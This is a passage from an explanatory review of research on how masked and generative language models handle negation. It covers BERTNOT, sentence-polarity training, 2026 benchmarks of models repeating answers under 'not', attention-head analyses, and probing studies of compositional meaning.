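3. Training then lowered the probability of the hidden word by using the penalty $-\log(1 - p)$. With natural logarithms, the penalty is 2.30 if the model gives "soul" a probability of .9, but only .11 if it gives a probability of .1.
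4. Other examples repeated the original sentence without negating it. For these, training penalised BERT for departing from its old predictions, so that it wouldn't simply learn to avoid words it had just read. The researchers applied the same penalty to ordinary Wikipedia sentences to preserve the rest of what BERT had learned.

They used 20,000 examples for each of the two objectives. In the results for negated LAMA, an error is a first answer that repeats the original sentence's correct word:

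| Source | Error on negated sentences, before | After | Accuracy on originals, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 8.61% | 2.10% | 13.53% | 13.97% |
| ConceptNet | 2.24% | 0.73% | 15.65% | 15.49% |
| T-REx | 21.42% | 11.86% | 29.10% | 29.25% |
| Google-RE | 3.76% | 1.10% | 10.24% | 10.31% |

The average error fell from about 9 to 4 per cent, with almost no loss of performance on the original sentences. Negated LAMA has no reference sentence before the blank, so BERTNOT must have learned more than to avoid repeating the previous sentence. But not all of the improvement came from the new penalty. A control model trained only to preserve its old predictions also improved on SQuAD, to an error of 4.97 per cent, though not on T-REx or Google-RE.

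The new answers varied in quality. For "iOS is not developed by ___", the first answer changed from "Apple" to "Microsoft", which makes the sentence true. For "Charles Nodier did not die in ___", it changed from "Paris" to "vain". Both count as successes in the error rate, although "did not die in vain" does not address where he died.

The benefit partly transferred to the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. After fine-tuning on RTE, a small dataset for this task, accuracy on examples with added negations was 74.5 per cent for BERTNOT and 65.5 per cent for ordinary BERT. On two much larger datasets, the gains were only 1.8 and 0.3 points. Hosseini and colleagues suspect that the longer fine-tuning made the model forget what it had learned about negation.

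The method also worked less well on BERT-large. With the original learning rate, which controls the size of each training adjustment, the model's errors on negated sentences rose slightly. A learning rate ten times as high reduced those errors, but accuracy on the original SQuAD sentences fell from 16.83 to 11.55 per cent. The researchers say the larger model needs further tuning.

### Predicting whether the next sentence is negative

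In *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation*, Rezaei and Blanco (2025) tried two kinds of extra training that don't involve filling in blanks. Both use pairs of consecutive sentences from Wikipedia, such as "The computer screen stayed blank" and "It didn't display any images".

In next-sentence polarity prediction, the model reads only the first sentence and predicts whether the next one will contain a negation. In the other task, the model reads both sentences and predicts whether the second really followed the first. Half the time, a program has reversed the second sentence by adding or removing a negation, producing sentences such as "It displayed some images". Because the program both adds and removes negations, a model can't succeed by treating every "not" as a sign of a mismatch.

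The researchers gave the models up to a million pairs and then tested them on LAMA without fine-tuning. They also fine-tuned and tested them on CondaQA, a set of questions about passages that contain negation. Each passage comes with three edited versions, and the consistency score counts a question only if the model answers it correctly for all four. The reversed-sentence task gave the better results overall:

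| | Error on negated T-REx | Accuracy on original T-REx | CondaQA accuracy | CondaQA consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 22.31% → 2.35% | 29.48% → 28.78% | 45.4% → 47.8% | 3.4% → 3.6% |
| BERT-large | 24.88% → 5.71% | 30.02% → 29.00% | 48.5% → 51.9% | 3.6% → 11.1% |
| RoBERTa-base | 11.36% → 0.31% | 11.93% → 11.28% | 48.2% → 57.3% | 2.4% → 17.6% |
| RoBERTa-large | 14.32% → 0.38% | 15.48% → 15.46% | 64.9% → 68.0% | 29.6% → 34.0% |

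The first column looks much better than BERTNOT's results, but Rezaei and Blanco warn that a model could reach zero error by answering negated sentences at random. Accuracy on the original sentences barely changed, which makes general damage unlikely but doesn't show that the new answers to the negated sentences were true or sensible. Next-sentence polarity prediction on its own also cut BERT-base's error on T-REx to 6.93 per cent. A better grasp of "not" is unlikely to explain this, since the task is only to predict whether the next sentence contains a negation, not to work out what the negation means.

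Combining the two tasks cut RoBERTa-large's accuracy on the original T-REx sentences from 15.48 to 3.68 per cent, so its low error on the negated ones (0.78 per cent) is weak evidence that it handles negation.

CondaQA is better evidence of transfer because a model has to give the right answer, not just avoid a wrong one. But some of the benefit may have little to do with negation, because BERT-large's accuracy rose by 3.9 points on the original passages and by 4.9 points on versions with the negation removed. Learning whether two sentences fit together may have improved its reading comprehension in general.

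The reversed-sentence task also raised BERT-base's score on the negated RTE examples from 52.7 to 74.5 per cent, the same score as BERTNOT. But Hosseini and colleagues had measured ordinary BERT-base at 65.5 per cent on this test. The two starting scores differ by almost 13 points, so it's unclear how much either method adds.

### Associations that outweigh "not"

Another cause often proposed is BERT's tendency to fill a blank with a word associated with the subject. In *Can Pretrained Language Models (Yet) Reason Deductively?* (2022), extra training designed to teach deductive reasoning raised BERT's error rate on negated examples from 18.63 to 98.36 per cent on one dataset and from 14.33 to 98.73 per cent on another. The paper attributes this to overfitting, mainly to words that occurred together in the training examples. The training apparently strengthened the link between a question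 and its usual answer without strengthening the effect of "not".

Experiments by Kassner and colleagues suggest how a strong pattern can make exceptions harder to learn. They trained a small, one-layer BERT on artificial facts that mostly followed a pattern within each group, just as most birds can fly. It memorised the regular facts perfectly but only about 80 per cent of the exceptions. When each exception appeared ten times, it learned them all, but its accuracy on the regular facts fell to about 90 per cent. A negated sentence is a similar exception, because the word that usually goes with the subject is wrong.

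Masked training produces these associations, so they fit the explanation based on the training objective. "Robin" helps to predict "bird" far more often than "not" rules "bird" out, so the objective strengthens the association much more than the exception. Negation is common in general, but blanks where it changes the answer are rare, and that rarity is what matters. The half-negative corpus shows that making negation more common isn't enough.

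A result from ordinary fine-tuning suggests that weak pressure to learn negation isn't the whole explanation either. Hossain and colleagues checked how often removing a negation would change the right answer in several benchmarks. It made no difference in 45.1 per cent of the negated examples in CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, and in 97.4 per cent of those in QQP, where a model decides whether two questions mean the same thing. Fine-tuning on QQP should therefore have put much less pressure on RoBERTa to learn negation. Yet when the negation did matter, its scores were lower by similar proportions, 24 per cent on CommonsenseQA and 21 per cent on QQP. The comparison is rough because the tasks also differ in other ways.

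The successful repairs still suggest that negation is weak because of the training objective and its examples rather than a basic limit of the network. BERTNOT has the same architecture as BERT-base, but training it on tens of thousands of well-chosen examples more than halved the average error that remained after training on billions of words. A more direct test would train two identical networks from scratch on the same English text, adding sentences whose negation determines the missing word for one network and the same number of ordinary sentences for the other.

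## Do current language models still repeat the answer under negation?

Many do, at least when the question is strange. In tests from October 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna gave the same answer to both questions in pairs such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" 52 per cent of the time. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 did so about 40 per cent of the time.

Unlike BERT, today's leading models write text from left to right and receive further training to follow instructions. Researchers therefore mostly ask them questions and read the replies, instead of masking a word and inspecting its probability. A reply shows only the model's preferred answer, so these tests are closer to Kassner and Schütze's comparison of first answers than to Ettinger's comparison of the probabilities of "bird" and "tree".

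Truong, Baldwin and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3 and similar models in *Language models are not naysayers*. The models often ignored negation, could hardly tell synonyms from antonyms, and reasoned poorly from negated statements. Larger models did no better, and sometimes did worse, unless they had also been trained to follow instructions.

### Who is not the father-in-law of Vita Herrera?

The October 2026 figures come from *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, a preprint by Yoon, Lim and colleagues. They took questions from six existing benchmarks and used a program to add "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" to each one. The table shows how often the two commercial models changed their answers:

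| Source | Example with "not" | Pairs | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | What is not the capital of India? | 37,426 | 55.3% | 66.3% |
| RippleEdits | The occupation of Enrico Chiesa is not ___ | 14,150 | 43.6% | 51.0% |
| PhantomWiki | Who is not the father-in-law of Vita Herrera? | 5,668 | 39.1% | 67.0% |
| SynthWorlds | Who did not influence the field of work of Vail Thorne? | 840 | 31.6% | 34.9% |
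| GQA | What is not the color of the clean shirt? | 15,912 | 61.4% | 73.7% |
| PTR | What is not the color of the sleep area of the bed? | 31,052 | 57.1% | 68.6% |

PopQA and RippleEdits test known facts. PhantomWiki and SynthWorlds require reasoning from supplied documents, and GQA and PTR contain questions about pictures. Yoon and colleagues used about half of the 105,048 pairs for these results and the rest for training and analysis.

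They started with 126,756 pairs and had GPT-5.6 Luna remove any negated question that was ungrammatical, ambiguous, or did not negate the original. Most of the removed pairs failed the last check, usually because they contained "never". "What is never the capital of India?" seems to be about all of history, while the original question is only about the present.

The scoring covers only questions that the model first answers correctly in their original form. GPT-5.6 Luna then judges whether the model's answer to the negated question means the same thing as its original answer. If it doesn't, Luna also judges whether the new answer is the right kind of thing, such as a city when the question is about a capital.

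The older overlap measure could count a true reply as a failure. Restricting the test to correct answers fixes this, because repeating a correct answer to the negated question is always false if we take the question literally. A changed answer can still be false. If a person has two occupations, the model might give one as the original answer and the other as the negated one. Yoon and colleagues removed questions with several correct answers from PhantomWiki, but they describe no such rule for the other sources.

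The averages for all eight models are:

| Model | Originals answered correctly | Answer changed under negation | Changed answer of the right kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4B | 32.6% | 39.1% | 94.3% |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 41.9% | 47.4% | 96.8% |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 44.8% | 62.6% | 97.8% |
| Qwen3.5, 9B | 47.2% | 52.9% | 96.6% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 39.3% | 28.9% | 87.2% |
| OLMo 3, 7B | 32.4% | 46.0% | 93.4% |
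| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.3% | 48.0% | 95.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.3% | 60.3% | 95.3% |

(The number before "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters. Llama and OLMo can't process pictures, so their averages cover only the four text sources.)

Within the Gemma family, larger models changed their answers more often. But size and general ability don't fully explain the results in the table. Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model, scored higher than both commercial models. On the four text sources alone, GPT-5.6 Luna averages 42.4 per cent, less than the small OLMo model. These comparisons are imperfect because each model was tested only on the questions it had answered correctly, so the sets of questions differ somewhat between models.

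The averages also give each source equal weight, although SynthWorlds supplies less than 1 per cent of the pairs. Without SynthWorlds, the averages would be 51.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Luna and 65.3 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5. Neither model was its developer's most capable in October 2026.

GPT-5.6 Luna was thus one of the models tested, and it also filtered the questions and judged the answers. To check its judgements, three of the researchers scored Gemma 3 12B's answers to 240 pairs. Luna matched their majority judgement on whether the answer was repeated in 100 of the 102 cases that reached that step. It probably recognises repeated answers reliably, but the check did not cover its judgements of its own answers.

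It is hard to say how much language models have improved since BERT. Claude Sonnet 5's repetition rate ranges from 26 per cent on GQA to 65 per cent on SynthWorlds. That overlaps with the range Hosseini and colleagues' results imply for BERT-large, but the questions differ too much to rank the two models. The type of question may affect the rate considerably, since GPT-3 changed its answer in every pair when Shivagunde and colleagues gave it simple category sentences.

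### Would anyone ask that?

"What is not the capital of Spain?" has thousands of correct answers, and hardly anyone would need one of them. The objection to "A robin is not a tree" applies here too. A model trained to help people might also treat the "not" as a slip and answer the question the person probably meant to ask. "Madrid" would then be a wrong answer to the literal question but a reasonable guess at what the person wanted.

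Yoon and colleagues did not screen out such questions. They instructed GPT-5.6 Luna to judge grammar rather than naturalness, and to accept questions that would be unusual in conversation. Three of the researchers also checked a sample for grammar and clarity, but the team did not have people answer the questions, so we don't know how often a person would say "Madrid", whether through inattention or a charitable reading.

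Some results fit poorly with the idea that models simply correct a slip in the question. RippleEdits uses incomplete statements, so there is no odd question to reinterpret, yet all eight models changed their answers less often on it than on PopQA. The two sources cover different facts, which may explain part of the difference.

The wording of the negation also matters. In one analysis, Gemma 3 12B repeated its answer under some forms of negation and changed it under others for 150 of 400 factual questions. A model that always ignored pointless negations would be more consistent. The published results combine the four forms of negation. Separate rates for each would be a better test of the idea, because somebody might type "not" by accident but is unlikely to type "by no means" that way.

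Yoon and colleagues do not say whether the two commercial models could write out intermediate reasoning before answering, as many current models can. A model that first wrote "The capital is Madrid, so any other city will do" would then only have to name another city. The paper includes the instructions given to the judge, but not the prompts used to obtain the answers. The rates of 48.0 and 60.3 per cent therefore may not apply to the same models with reasoning turned on, or with an instruction to take every question literally.

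### Confident answers and favourite alternatives

When asked for a different answer, such as a city other than Spain's capital, the six open models repeated their original answer more often when they had been more confident in it. Yoon and colleagues measured confidence as the average log probability of the answer's tokens. The strength of the pattern varied by model. The pattern resembles BERT's behaviour on "A beagle is not a type of ___", where "dog" had such a high probability without "not" that adding the word made little difference.

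Models also tend to give one answer most often for each kind of negated question. A model that says "Paris" whenever it is asked what is not a given country's capital will be right for Spain, India and almost every other country, but wrong for France. Yoon and colleagues compared cases where the original answer was also the model's most common answer under negation with cases where it wasn't. In 42 of 44 combinations of model and source, the answer changed less often when the two matched. For Gemma 3 12B, they report that the answer changed 34.2 per cent of the time when the two matched and 53.2 per cent when they did not.

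A changed answer therefore doesn't always show that the model worked out what to exclude. A model that always answered "Paris" would get an almost perfect score on negated questions about capitals without using the fact that Spain's capital is Madrid.

### The negation registers, but something else wins

Ettinger scored negation more strictly than role reversal. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) applied a version of each standard to the same sentences and got very different results.

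The test contains 648 pairs of prompts based on 162 questions. One pair is "An animal that is not an amphibian is a ___" and the same sentence without "not". Each pair has two candidate answers, one correct for each version. A model is *accurate* on the negated prompt if it gives the correct candidate, such as "mammal", a higher probability than the other, such as "frog". It is *sensitive* if adding "not" raises the ratio of the probability of "mammal" to that of "frog", even if "frog" remains more probable.

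With invented numbers, suppose "frog" is 100 times as probable as "mammal" without "not" and 5 times as probable with it. The negation has changed the ratio twentyfold in the right direction, but the model still answers "frog". It passes on sensitivity and fails on accuracy. Six open models gave these results:

| Model | Correct without "not" | Correct with "not" | Sensitive to "not" | Correct with "not" after switching off later attention |
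|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 95.2% | 50.5% | 97.4% | 67.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5% | 57.6% | 96.0% | 65.4% |
| Qwen3 | 91.8% | 55.7% | 95.2% | 64.2% |
| Gemma 2 | 96.5% | 49.7% | 97.5% | 66.1% |
| Mistral 0.1 | 96.3% | 45.2% | 95.1% | 65.9% |
| OLMo 2 | 96.3% | 54.0% | 97.8% | 68.7% |

These models weren't guessing, even though their accuracy was about 50 per cent. The sum used earlier for BERT, $A + N - 1$, is the share of pairs with two right answers minus the share with two wrong ones. It ranges from .42 for Mistral to .51 for Qwen2.5, compared with zero for BERT on the robin sentences. So these models switched correctly from one candidate to the other in at least two-fifths of the pairs.

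The last column comes from an experiment in which Zhou and colleagues restricted the models' attention heads. From a chosen layer onwards, each position could draw only on itself and the first token, which carries no meaning. Accuracy on the negated prompts rose by between 8 and 21 percentage points. They conclude that attention in the later layers promotes words associated with the negated term, such as "frog" for "amphibian", and so overrides earlier layers that had handled the "not" correctly. The gains may be slightly too high because they chose the best starting layer for each model using the same prompts. Even with the restriction, the models ranked the wrong answer higher on about a third of the negated prompts.

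When Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B processed negation correctly, their middle layers mostly combined "not" with the next word into a new idea. For "not gas", they promoted words like "solid". The same layers also suppressed the negated idea, but more weakly.

Yoon and colleagues put more weight on suppression. In Gemma 3 12B, they found attention heads that retrieve the original answer from words such as "Spain" and do so less under negation. When the model changed its answer under negation, one head's attention to those words fell from 36.3 per cent in the original questions to 8.6 per cent in the negated ones. When the model repeated its answer, it fell only from 38.1 to 17.2 per cent. Other heads promoted the right category, and certain neurons promoted particular members of it, such as "Paris" among the capitals.

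The researchers tested whether these components matter by artificially strengthening the effects of negation in 606 cases where Gemma had repeated its answer. Doubling the change in 256 selected neurons cut repetition from 100 to 58.6 per cent. Removing what the selected heads contributed from the answer words cut it only to 94.9 per cent. Weak suppression by those heads therefore accounts for little of the repetition, at least on its own.

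One proposed explanation for the effect of confidence is that negation fails when the correction is too weak to overcome a strongly supported answer. A check in the same study doesn't support the simplest version of this explanation. The heads' contribution to the original answer was no greater in failures than in successes for any of the four models tested, and it was smaller in Gemma 3 4B. Confident answers may get their extra support from elsewhere in the network.

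Both studies place the failure after the model has registered the negation. Kletz and colleagues found something similar in BERT-large, whose vectors encoded whether a verb was negated even though its answers often didn't reflect this. Yoon and colleagues also contrast their models with people, who on some accounts retrieve the original statement and use it to decide what to exclude. That contrast is less well supported, because Nieuwland and Kuperberg's readers did not follow such a fixed sequence when reading natural sentences.

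### Training a model to move further from "Madrid"

If a model's correction points the right way but is too small, training could enlarge it. Yoon and colleagues did this with a method that builds a target from the model's own scores. Let $z_{\text{orig}}$ be its scores for all the words after the original question and $z_{\text{neg}}$ its scores after the negated one. The target is

$$\tilde z = z_{\text{orig}} + \beta\,(z_{\text{neg}} - z_{\text{orig}})$$

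where $\beta$ is at least 1. They chose the smallest $\beta$ that puts another word ahead of the original answer by as much as the original answer had led before.

Suppose "Madrid" scores 10 and "Paris" 6 on the original question, and "Madrid" scores 8 and "Paris" 7 on the negated one. "Madrid" still scores higher, but the gap shrinks from 4 points to 1. With $\beta$ at about 2.67, "Madrid" falls to 4.67 and "Paris" rises to 8.67, so "Paris" leads by 4. If the original gap were larger, the reversal would have to be larger too.

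They trained Gemma 3 12B on about 15,000 pairs from PopQA and tested it on the other five sources, alongside two simpler methods:

| | Answer changed | Changed answer of the right kind | Variety of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.9% | 96.6% | 80.1% |
| Enlarging the model's own correction | 85.0% | 97.6% | 76.3% |
| Penalising the original answer | 89.4% | 57.7% | 84.5% |
| Training on chosen alternatives | 86.5% | 99.1% | 39.1% |

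(Variety is the share of answers other than the most common one.)

Hosseini and colleagues trained BERTNOT by penalising the original answer. This method changed slightly more answers than the new method, but over two-fifths of the replacement answers were in the wrong category. BERTNOT's completion "Charles Nodier did not die in vain" had hinted at this problem. Training on chosen alternatives kept answers in the right category but taught the model to rely on a few answers.

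The new method lowered Gemma's average score on four general benchmarks only slightly, from 78.0 to 77.7. But Yoon and colleagues report that, after this training, the answer changed in 40.2 per cent of cases when it matched the model's preferred answer and in 67.1 per cent when it didn't. Those rates are hard to reconcile with an overall rate of 85 per cent, so the size of the improvement needs an independent check.

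### "Incorrect" and "not correct"

English can also express negation with a prefix, as in "unhappy" or "incorrect". Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, compared this form with "not" in yes-or-no questions. One item begins "Savir must be at the party". The model is then asked either whether it is *incorrect* that Savir will probably be there or whether it is *not correct* that he will. The researchers count "no" as the right answer to both questions.

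Across 29 models, accuracy was 52.3 per cent with the prefix and 33.6 per cent with "not". Some of the best models had the largest gaps:

| Model | Accuracy with prefix | Accuracy with "not" | Answered "yes" with prefix | Answered "yes" with "not" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.5% | 17.5% | 23.5% | 84.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.1% | 20.8% | 10.0% | 66.4% |
| Gemma 4, 31B | 91.5% | 37.2% | 18.1% | 56.5% |
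| GPT-5.4-mini | 63.2% | 29.8% | 23.8% | 58.3% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 17.5 per cent on yes-or-no questions, far below what guessing would give, so it must have interpreted most of the "not" questions in the opposite way from the researchers. English allows both interpretations. "Is it not correct that Savir will probably be there?" can be a request for agreement, like "Isn't it?", and the natural reply is then "yes". Hasan and colleagues note this ambiguity.

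A model that ignored "not" would also say "yes", so that answer could mean either that the model failed to process the word or that it read the question sensibly. The gap is stronger evidence for avoiding questions of this form than for the claim that "not" is harder than a prefix. Hasan and colleagues also turned off step-by-step reasoning where they could, so the figures are for immediate answers.

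On questions about ordinary passages, negative prefixes and suffixes do not seem to be easier than single words such as "not". *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (Tan and Blanco, 2026) divided the CondaQA questions by type of negation. Before any extra training on negation, RoBERTa-large got 57.2 per cent right for single words and 51.3 per cent for prefixes and suffixes. The left-to-right model Llama 3.2 3B scored 60.5 and 56.4 per cent, while BERT-large did about equally well on both (46.9 and 47.0 per cent).

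Extra training on negative prefixes and suffixes did help. Tan and Blanco trained models on Rezaei and Blanco's task of predicting whether the next sentence would contain a negation, but used 214 negative expressions instead of three. RoBERTa-large's overall accuracy on CondaQA rose from 54.1 to 68.0 per cent after training on prefixes and suffixes, and to 65.2 per cent after training on single-word negations.

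Much of that gain may be unrelated to negation. A control version of RoBERTa-large, trained to recognise consecutive sentences using only text without negation, reached 63.9 per cent. The same control training lowered the other three models' scores, so Tan and Blanco conclude that learning about negation produced the gains. That conclusion fits those three models better than RoBERTa. RoBERTa's advantage from prefixes and suffixes over single words also shrank to 0.3 points when the researchers balanced the number of expressions of each type.

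### When the rules for "not" are explicit

Some current models handle negation perfectly in a formal setting. *Not What You Meant* (2026) tested whether models could follow a stated definition of "not" in logic programs, which are sets of rules for deriving facts. For example, with the rules "p holds if q does not" and "q holds if p does not", p is acceptable under one definition because it holds in at least one consistent solution. It fails under another because it doesn't hold in all of them, and it is undefined under a third.

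Claude Sonnet 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 100 per cent under all four definitions in the main test. The older o4-mini, also from OpenAI, scored between 98 and 100 per cent on three of them and 81 per cent on the one that leaves some statements undefined. In the October study, however, Claude Sonnet 5 repeated its answer to about 40 per cent of the negated questions. It can evidently apply "not" accurately when the task makes the meaning explicit, but the studies differ in too many ways to show whether the explicit rules, the formal language or the chance to reason explains the difference.

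Negation also seems to cause GPT-5 little extra trouble in logic puzzles about relations such as "in front of" and "behind". *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a consistency score of 90.0 for GPT-5 when some premises appeared in an equivalent negated form, compared with 97.0 when the researchers sent the same prompt twice. But rewording the premises without negation gave scores between 89.8 and 92.9, so most of the drop probably comes from the rewording.

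A small model's score on a negation test can depend more on the required answer format than on the negation. In *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026) gave Qwen3-4B ten examples and asked it which words a "not" applied to. It got 76.0 per cent right when it had to copy out the words, 32.6 per cent when it had to give only the last of them, and none when it had to mark each word with a 0 or a 1.

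### Newer masked models

Masked models are still in use, and several teams have modernised them. *NeoBERT* (2025) compares its model with BERT, RoBERTa and ModernBERT, another recent successor to BERT. NeoBERT has fewer parameters than BERT-large (250 million against 350 million) but was trained on 2.8 terabytes of text, compared with 13 gigabytes for BERT and 160 for RoBERTa. If RoBERTa-large handles negation better than BERT-large because it was trained on more text, NeoBERT should do better still.

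Recent negation studies don't test this on newer masked models, since both Rezaei and Blanco and Tan and Blanco used BERT and RoBERTa as their masked models. The 2026 results for those two models are consistent with earlier findings. After ordinary training to judge whether one sentence follows from another, BERT-large and RoBERTa-large each got only 6 per cent right on NMoNLI, where negation reverses the usual direction of an inference. For example, "She has roses" implies "She has flowers", but "She has no flowers" implies "She has no roses". A model that ignored the negation would get almost everything wrong, as these did. When Tan and Blanco trained the masked models directly on sets of this kind, accuracy often exceeded 99 per cent, which again suggests that the main obstacle is the usual training rather than the network.

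A newer kind of masked model can also answer questions at length. *Can You Detect the Difference?* (2025) describes one such model, LLaDA, which uses the words on both sides of a blank, as BERT does. LLaDA is trained on text with anywhere from none to all of the words masked, so it can start from a completely blank reply and fill it in over several rounds. After each round it can mask the words it is least confident in and predict them again, which BERT does not do. This revision would probably not help with negation if LLaDA's errors resemble those of the models that Yoon and colleagues tested, because those models were most likely to repeat an answer when they were confident in it.

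## Do these failures show that the models cannot compose meaning?

These failures alone do not show that the models cannot compose meaning. A model that puts the wrong word in a blank may never have worked out what the negated sentence meant, or it may have worked it out and still favoured a strongly associated word. The most probable word may also be a poor guide to what a model has understood. Choosing between these explanations requires a precise definition of composition and evidence from outside cloze tests.

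### What composition requires

Ettinger, Elgohary and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Composition in Sentence Vector Representations*, define composition as systematically deriving a sentence's meaning from its parts. English speakers have never seen their example, "The turquoise giraffe recited the sonnet but did not forgive the flight attendant", yet they understand at once that the giraffe did the reciting and did not forgive the attendant. Without composition, they would have to memorise every possible sentence.

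The idea can be written as a rule. If a grammatical construction $k$ combines the parts $a$ and $b$, the meaning $m$ of the result is

$$m(k(a,b)) = F_k(m(a), m(b))$$

The function $F_k$ belongs to the construction and stays the same whatever words fill it. For the negation of a whole sentence $S$, with 1 for true and 0 for false, the rule is

$$m(\text{not } S) = 1 - m(S)$$

Three requirements follow:

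- "Not" must work alike on familiar and unfamiliar content, because the rule uses only the truth value of $S$. Someone who has heard that a blick is a dax can tell that "A blick is not a dax" is false without knowing what either word means.
- The result must depend on structure and not only on which words occur. Swapping "waitress" and "customer" puts the same meanings into different slots of $F_k$. A method that just averages the word vectors can't register the swap, because $a + b = b + a$.
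- Negation must reach the right part of the sentence. "The professor is not helping the student who is sleeping" and "The professor is helping the student who is not sleeping" contain the same words, but one denies the helping and the other denies the sleeping.

The blick example tests composition, which is separate from predicting the next word and does not require a link between words and things. *Large Language Models* (2023) describes a contrast that Bender and Koller drew in 2020 between mastering linguistic form and grasping meaning outside language. The example does not settle whether a model grasps meaning outside language.

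### Three explanations

One explanation is that the models don't compose meaning. *Compositional and Lexical Semantics in RoBERTa, BERT and DistilBERT* (Staliūnaitė and Iacobacci) says that neural networks generally fail to use the compositional structure of language and often rely on superficial features. *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis* (Sinha, Jia and colleagues, 2021) argues more specifically that masked models succeed mostly because they have learned which words occur together, including complicated patterns among many words.

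Others think that the models do compose meaning but that word association often outweighs the composed meaning. Papadimitriou and colleagues argue this for grammatical roles, saying that a model can rely heavily on the usual meanings of words and still override them when the word order requires it. Zhou and colleagues argue similarly about negation in recent models, where they found that later layers override a correct result from earlier ones.

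Cloze tests may also be unable to settle the question, because they measure prediction. Gubelmann and Handschuh's objection to isolated sentences lends some support to this view. Staliūnaitė and Iacobacci doubt that BERT composes, but they don't accept either of Ettinger's tests as evidence. They say that the robin test depends on the typical meanings of its nouns, and would prefer a context in which "Robin" could be anything, even the name of a tree. They also object that a model could favour "served" after "the waitress had" merely because that order is more common. Their criticism therefore applies to BERT's success with roles as well as its failure with negation.

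The explanations lead to different expectations:

| Test | The model doesn't compose | Association outweighs composition | Prediction is the wrong measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examine the model's vectors | The words are there, but no combined meaning | A combined meaning is there, but the answer doesn't reflect it | Either is possible |
| Use content without strong associations | Errors continue | Errors become rarer | Either is possible |
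| Ask a question with a definite answer | Errors continue | Errors continue where associations are strong | Errors largely disappear |
| Weaken the association inside the model | No improvement | The right answer emerges | Either is possible |

### Which verb does "not" belong to?

Ettinger and colleagues looked for composition in sentence encoders, networks that turn a whole sentence into one vector. They trained a classifier to answer questions about a sentence from its vector. In one task, the sentence contained two verbs and one negation, and the classifier had to decide whether a given verb was negated. In another, it had to decide whether a given noun was the agent of a given verb.

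The researchers took several precautions against shortcuts. They generated the sentences with a program, which let them vary the grammar while controlling the vocabulary. They often put an adverb between "not" and its verb, as in "not actually helping", and tested the classifier on adverbs that were absent from its training data. The role test likewise used new pairs of nouns and verbs. As a check, they also tested a plain average of word vectors, which contains no information about word order and should therefore score about 50 per cent.

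| Encoder | Does the noun come before the verb? | Is the noun the agent? | Is the verb negated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of word vectors | 55.0% | 51.3% | 50.9% |
| Autoencoder | 92.9% | 63.7% | 99.0% |
| Skip-Thought, one direction | 93.2% | 62.3% | 96.6% |
| Skip-Thought, both directions | 88.7% | 63.2% | 74.7% |
| InferSent | 86.4% | 50.1% | 97.2% |

(The autoencoder learned to reconstruct its input sentence, Skip-Thought to predict neighbouring sentences, and InferSent to judge whether one sentence follows from another.)

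Most of the encoders recorded which verb was negated but hardly recorded who did what. InferSent scored no better than chance on roles, although many researchers had expected its training to encourage composition.

Ettinger and colleagues suspect that the encoders scored high on negation because they simply linked "not" to the next verb, which always works in sentences like theirs. That method would fail on "The customer did not, the waitress says, complain", where the next verb is "says". They point out that an encoder reading backwards meets the verb before the "not", which could explain the lower score of the two-directional Skip-Thought. But InferSent also reads in both directions and scored 97.2 per cent, so reading direction can't be the whole explanation.

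BERT came out shortly afterwards. In a 2019 talk, *NLP representations from a perspective of human cognition*, Ettinger reported an informal follow-up in which Davis Yoshida ran the role task on newer models. The best results from several ways of extracting a sentence vector were 63.0 per cent for BERT, 61.4 per cent for GPT and 68.6 per cent for ELMo. BERT thus did no better than the autoencoder. This is consistent with the weak results that Denning and colleagues later obtained from BERT's sentence vectors.

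Ettinger's cloze tests showed the opposite pattern, with BERT responding more reliably to a role swap than to "not". The two studies used different models and measures, so their results don't contradict each other. But neither negation nor role reversal is consistently harder for neural networks.

### Traces of "not" in the other words

The tests that accompanied the Negator showed that BERT-large's vector for a verb encodes whether the verb is negated. Celikkanat and colleagues had found in 2020 that the vectors of the verb's subject and object also contain this information. *Probing structural constraints of negation in Pretrained Language Models* (Kletz, Candito and Amsili, 2024) extended the test to words from anywhere in the sentence. Its classifiers received the vector of one random word, excluding "not" and auxiliaries such as "did", and predicted whether the sentence contained "not".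 Their accuracy was between 72.1 and 76.6 per cent for the two sizes of BERT and RoBERTa, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

The researchers then tested whether these traces follow the scope of the negation, the part of the sentence that it reverses. In "I see I don't know anyone here, I must leave", the scope covers the middle clause but not "I see" or "I must leave". At the same distance from "not", predictions from words inside the scope were more accurate than predictions from words outside it, by an average of 2.6 to 3.5 percentage points.

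That looks like evidence that negation reaches the right part of the sentence, but a control experiment suggests otherwise. Kletz and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large classifiers to detect four ordinary words in the same way, and compared words in the same clause with words outside it:

| Word to detect | Accuracy | Advantage inside the scope or clause |
|---|---|---|
| not | 76.6% | 2.6 points |
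| often | 77.1% | 5.5 points |
| house | 79.1% | 4.7 points |
| wrote | 81.2% | 3.3 points |
| big | 75.2% | 1.1 points |

The advantages aren't strictly comparable, because the researchers defined the scope of "not" slightly more narrowly than a clause. Still, "not" leaves no stronger trace than "house", which doesn't reverse anything. The scope of a negation is often its clause, so a model that records which words share a clause will seem to record scope too.

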